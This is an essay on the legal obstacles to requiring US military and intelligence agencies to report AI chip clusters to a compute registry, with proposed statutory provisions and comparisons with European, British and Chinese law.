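In 1986 radioactive material spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to fine the Air Force $102,500, mainly for failing to report the spill properly. The Air Force replied that one part of the executive branch can't punish another unless the president has first settled the matter.

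The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989) rejected most of this argument. The president must have the chance to review such a dispute, but if he chooses not to, the regulator may issue its fine. But the NRC could not sue the Air Force for the money. Federal courts decide only disputes between real opponents, and in the office's view two agencies under the same president are legally one party. The Atomic Energy Act avoided the problem by letting the Attorney General decide whether to collect.

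The 1997 opinion applied this reasoning to the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA could then impose fines of up to $25,000 a day. In 2000 the Office of Legal Counsel applied it to leaking underground fuel tanks, again over the Pentagon's objections. A registry could therefore have a constitutional power to fine the Army for not reporting its chips, provided that the statute clearly grants it and leaves the president free to step in. In practice such a dispute would go roughly like this:

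1. The registrar notifies the Army of a violation and proposes a penalty.
2. The Army contests it at a hearing or in talks with the registrar.
3. If they can't agree, either side takes the matter to the Attorney General, the White House budget office or the president.
4. The president, or whoever he chooses, upholds the penalty, reduces it or drops it.

This procedure would work for a late form or a careless count. It offers nothing against an omission that the president approves of.

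An order to comply has the same weakness. Tjoflat's opinion in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* recounts that the EPA ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to take costly steps after it had rebuilt parts of nine coal plants without permits. The authority thought the EPA had misread the law and refused. In 2003 the appeals court ruled that the authority could ignore the order until the EPA proved the violation in court. The authority can conduct its own lawsuits, so a court could at least hear the dispute. The Army and the CIA depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court, and it would not sue them on behalf of a registrar.

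Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, gives the White House more control over these disputes. It requires agencies that Congress designed to be independent, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. It also makes the legal interpretations of the president and the Attorney General binding on every employee of the executive branch. If the registrar's lawyers believed the law covered a cluster at NSA headquarters at Fort Meade and the Attorney General disagreed, the registrar would have to adopt the Attorney General's view. A later president could revoke the order, but while it is in force, the executive branch would have to read a vague definition of military clusters the way the White House preferred.

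### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In 1935 the Supreme Court approved this for the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 case.

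Under the majority's theory, usually called the unitary executive, the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him, and he can hold them to account only if he can remove them. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the members of dozens of similar commissions to have lost their protection too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a chip registry lacks.

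The majority did not fully define executive power, but the Congressional Research Service quotes its view that an agency uses that power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A registry that makes companies report and fines those that don't seems to meet that description. If it does, the president could remove its director at will, whatever the statute said.

The ruling probably affects disputes between agencies as well. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads serve at the pleasure of the president to take their legal disputes to the Attorney General, and only encourages others to do so. If the members of the NRC now serve at the president's pleasure, the requirement presumably applies to them, and it would apply to a registrar in the same way.

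Defenders of the unitary executive would see this as an advantage for a military registry. Someone has to decide when a registrar and a general disagree about whether a cluster's existence can safely be recorded. They would argue that it should be the president, whom voters can remove for deciding badly, rather than a registrar with a fixed term who doesn't answer to voters. The argument is stronger for military secrets than for the FTC's consumer cases, because the president is commander in chief.

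The case for congressional power starts from Article I, which lets Congress raise armies, make rules for governing them and control the money they spend, and requires a regular public account of that money. The only way of removing officials that the Constitution mentions is impeachment. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) argues that the majority selected its historical evidence to suit its conclusion. The six justices in the majority will probably decide the next case as well, whoever is right about the history.

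The two views differ less on agencies' duty to report to a registry than on its director's job security. Under *Slaughter*, a president can fire officials but can't cancel a statute. If Congress orders the NSA to report its chips and the president fires the registrar who asks for them, the NSA still has a legal duty to report. In the 1952 steel seizure case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. But it is difficult to find someone who can enforce the NSA's duty.

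Congress could put part of the registry in the legislative branch. According to HR Dive, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them upon the president. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), officials whom Congress appoints can gather information, since Congress could give the same task to its own committees. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO could therefore count and inspect military chips if Congress widened its access, but it could not give the Pentagon orders or fine a company.

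That suggests two offices. A registrar in the Commerce Department would collect reports from companies and enforce the reporting requirement. GAO would collect the defense and intelligence agencies' compute total and compare it with the Commerce Department's figures to look for a gap. The president could fire the registrar but would have much less influence over GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term. The Pentagon could still refuse GAO's request, and GAO has a poor record in court, but a refusal would immediately become a dispute with Congress.

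The Congressional Research Service also mentions ways to make an executive agency harder for a president to control, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. These rules would suit a registry badly, because a minority of members, or a few vacancies like those at the nuclear safety board, could block its work.

### What the statute should contain

The following provisions would deal with most of these obstacles. The numbers of days are suggestions.

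| Provision | What it would require | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Named agencies | "Person" includes every federal agency, with the Pentagon, NNSA and each intelligence agency listed, despite the NSA and CIA secrecy laws | The Clean Air Act's 1977 definition |
| Scope | Every cluster above a fixed number of chips, whatever its purpose | The 2024 proposal's single performance threshold |
| Disputes over scope | One named official decides within 30 days and sends both sides' arguments to Congress, and the agency reports its count in the meantime | Referral to the budget office in pollution disputes |
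| Cleared staff | A decision on each clearance within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal | None that is close |
| Deadline for answers | 30 days, after which silence counts as a refusal | GAO's 20-day demand letters |
| Exemptions | The president signs each one, for a single cluster and at most a year, and it never covers the chip count | Presidential exemptions from waste law |
| Notice to Congress | The intelligence and armed services committees learn of any exemption or refusal within seven days | Inspectors general of intelligence agencies |
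| Consequence | The agency can't spend money on new AI chips until it reports | Conditions in defense spending laws |

Someone in the executive branch will have to decide disputes over scope, since courts are unlikely to hear a case between two agencies. The budget director is a reasonable choice, because the budget office already sees the agencies' spending and doesn't run clusters. The president could overrule the director, and the statute shouldn't prevent this, because the Justice Department treats the president's chance to review such disputes as the least the Constitution requires. The statute can, however, require the president to overrule the director in writing. A company that runs a classified cloud could get a court to decide if the registrar ordered it to report and an agency told it not to, because the company would then have a real dispute with the government.

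A hostile agency could cause delay most easily through security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the government's background checks, is part of the Pentagon. Congress could assign the checks to the FBI, which already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but the FBI also does intelligence work and would be on the register too. A deadline for completing the checks probably matters more than which agency does them.

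When the Director of National Intelligence blocks an investigation by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, the director must already send the congressional intelligence committees a statement of the reasons within seven days, classified if necessary. For covert operations, Congress requires a written finding by the president and, in the most sensitive cases, lets him tell only eight congressional leaders. A registry law could also allow disclosure to only those eight leaders for an extremely secret cluster. If presidents can accept this arrangement for covert operations, they would find it hard to explain why a chip count needs more protection.

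The Justice Department has long objected to laws that make executive officials report to Congress without first letting the president review what they send. The statute could reduce the conflict by having the president send the notice. It could also have GAO tell Congress when an expected report doesn't arrive, because the president has no claim to supervise GAO.

Of the possible consequences for breaking a registry law, withholding money depends least on the Justice Department. Congress did this in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which held back a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited videos of strikes on boats. A similar condition for chips would have to be proportionate to the violation. The Army knows Congress would never cut off its fuel over a missing report, so a threat not to pay for its next 20,000 chips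 would be more believable.

Officials who spend money against Congress's prohibition can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties. Prosecutors have apparently never used those penalties, but budget officers take the act seriously because a violation can end a career. The registry law would need a wartime exception, such as a 30-day waiver signed by the president. It would also need to cover rented computing, or an agency whose chip funds were frozen could rent Amazon's chips instead.

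Congress could back this up with the ban suggested earlier on delivering large numbers of AI chips to unregistered buyers. The registrar could enforce the ban against sellers such as Nvidia or Dell in an ordinary court, so no agency would have to sue another, and whether the Army is a "person" would matter less. A president could still tell the registrar not to enforce the ban, but a company might hesitate to rely on that because the next administration could fine it for the same sale.

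### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union could not order its members' armed forces to register their chips. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A defense ministry could cite Article 346 to avoid answering almost any question from a European registrar.

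The EU's Court of Justice has applied this caution even to a treaty with no general exception for defense. *Commission v United Kingdom* (2005), case C-61/03, concerned Jason, a small reactor that the navy used for training at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. When Britain dismantled it, the European Commission wanted the data on radioactive waste that the Euratom Treaty requires. The Court ruled that the treaty did not cover military uses of nuclear energy. It reasoned that if the drafters had meant to include them, they would have written rules to protect defense secrets. A court might likewise decide that a registry regulation that does not mention the military does not cover it.

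In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that EU law applied when governments made telecom companies keep or hand over data for intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. An EU registry could presumably require a cloud company to report its chips, including those that a defense ministry rents, unless the ministry's government invoked Article 346 to stop it. Each of the 27 member states would have to pass its own law to cover clusters that armies and spy agencies run themselves.

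Britain has fewer legal obstacles, because no court can strike down an act of Parliament. The main pitfall is a presumption, similar to the American one about "persons", that an act doesn't bind the Crown unless it says so or clearly implies it. The Crown includes the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies. In *Lord Advocate v Dumbarton District Council* (1990), the ministry had taken over part of a public road to improve the fence at its Faslane submarine base, and the local councils objected that it lacked their permission. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the ministry didn't need permission, because the planning and roads laws did not bind the Crown.

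A British registry act would cover the military and intelligence agencies if it included a sentence saying that it binds the Crown, as many British acts do. These acts usually add that the Crown can't commit a crime under the act but that a court may declare its conduct unlawful. The Data Protection Act 2018 binds the Crown and also offers a model for exemptions. A senior minister can certify that national security requires an exemption, and anyone directly affected by the certificate can appeal to a tribunal. A compute registry would need someone else to bring the appeal, since nobody outside the government would know that a secret cluster had been left out. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who already inspects the intelligence agencies, could bring it.

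Article 54 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the rules on protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. If China created a compute registry on this pattern, a civilian ministry would register companies' clusters, and the commission would decide whether to keep a separate registry for military clusters.

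Xi Jinping heads both the commission and the Communist Party, so he could order the military to share its figures without changing any law. He could also withdraw the order without announcing it. An American negotiator could learn from Article 54 who writes the rules for China's military data, but would have no public way to find out whether those rules require anyone to count chips.
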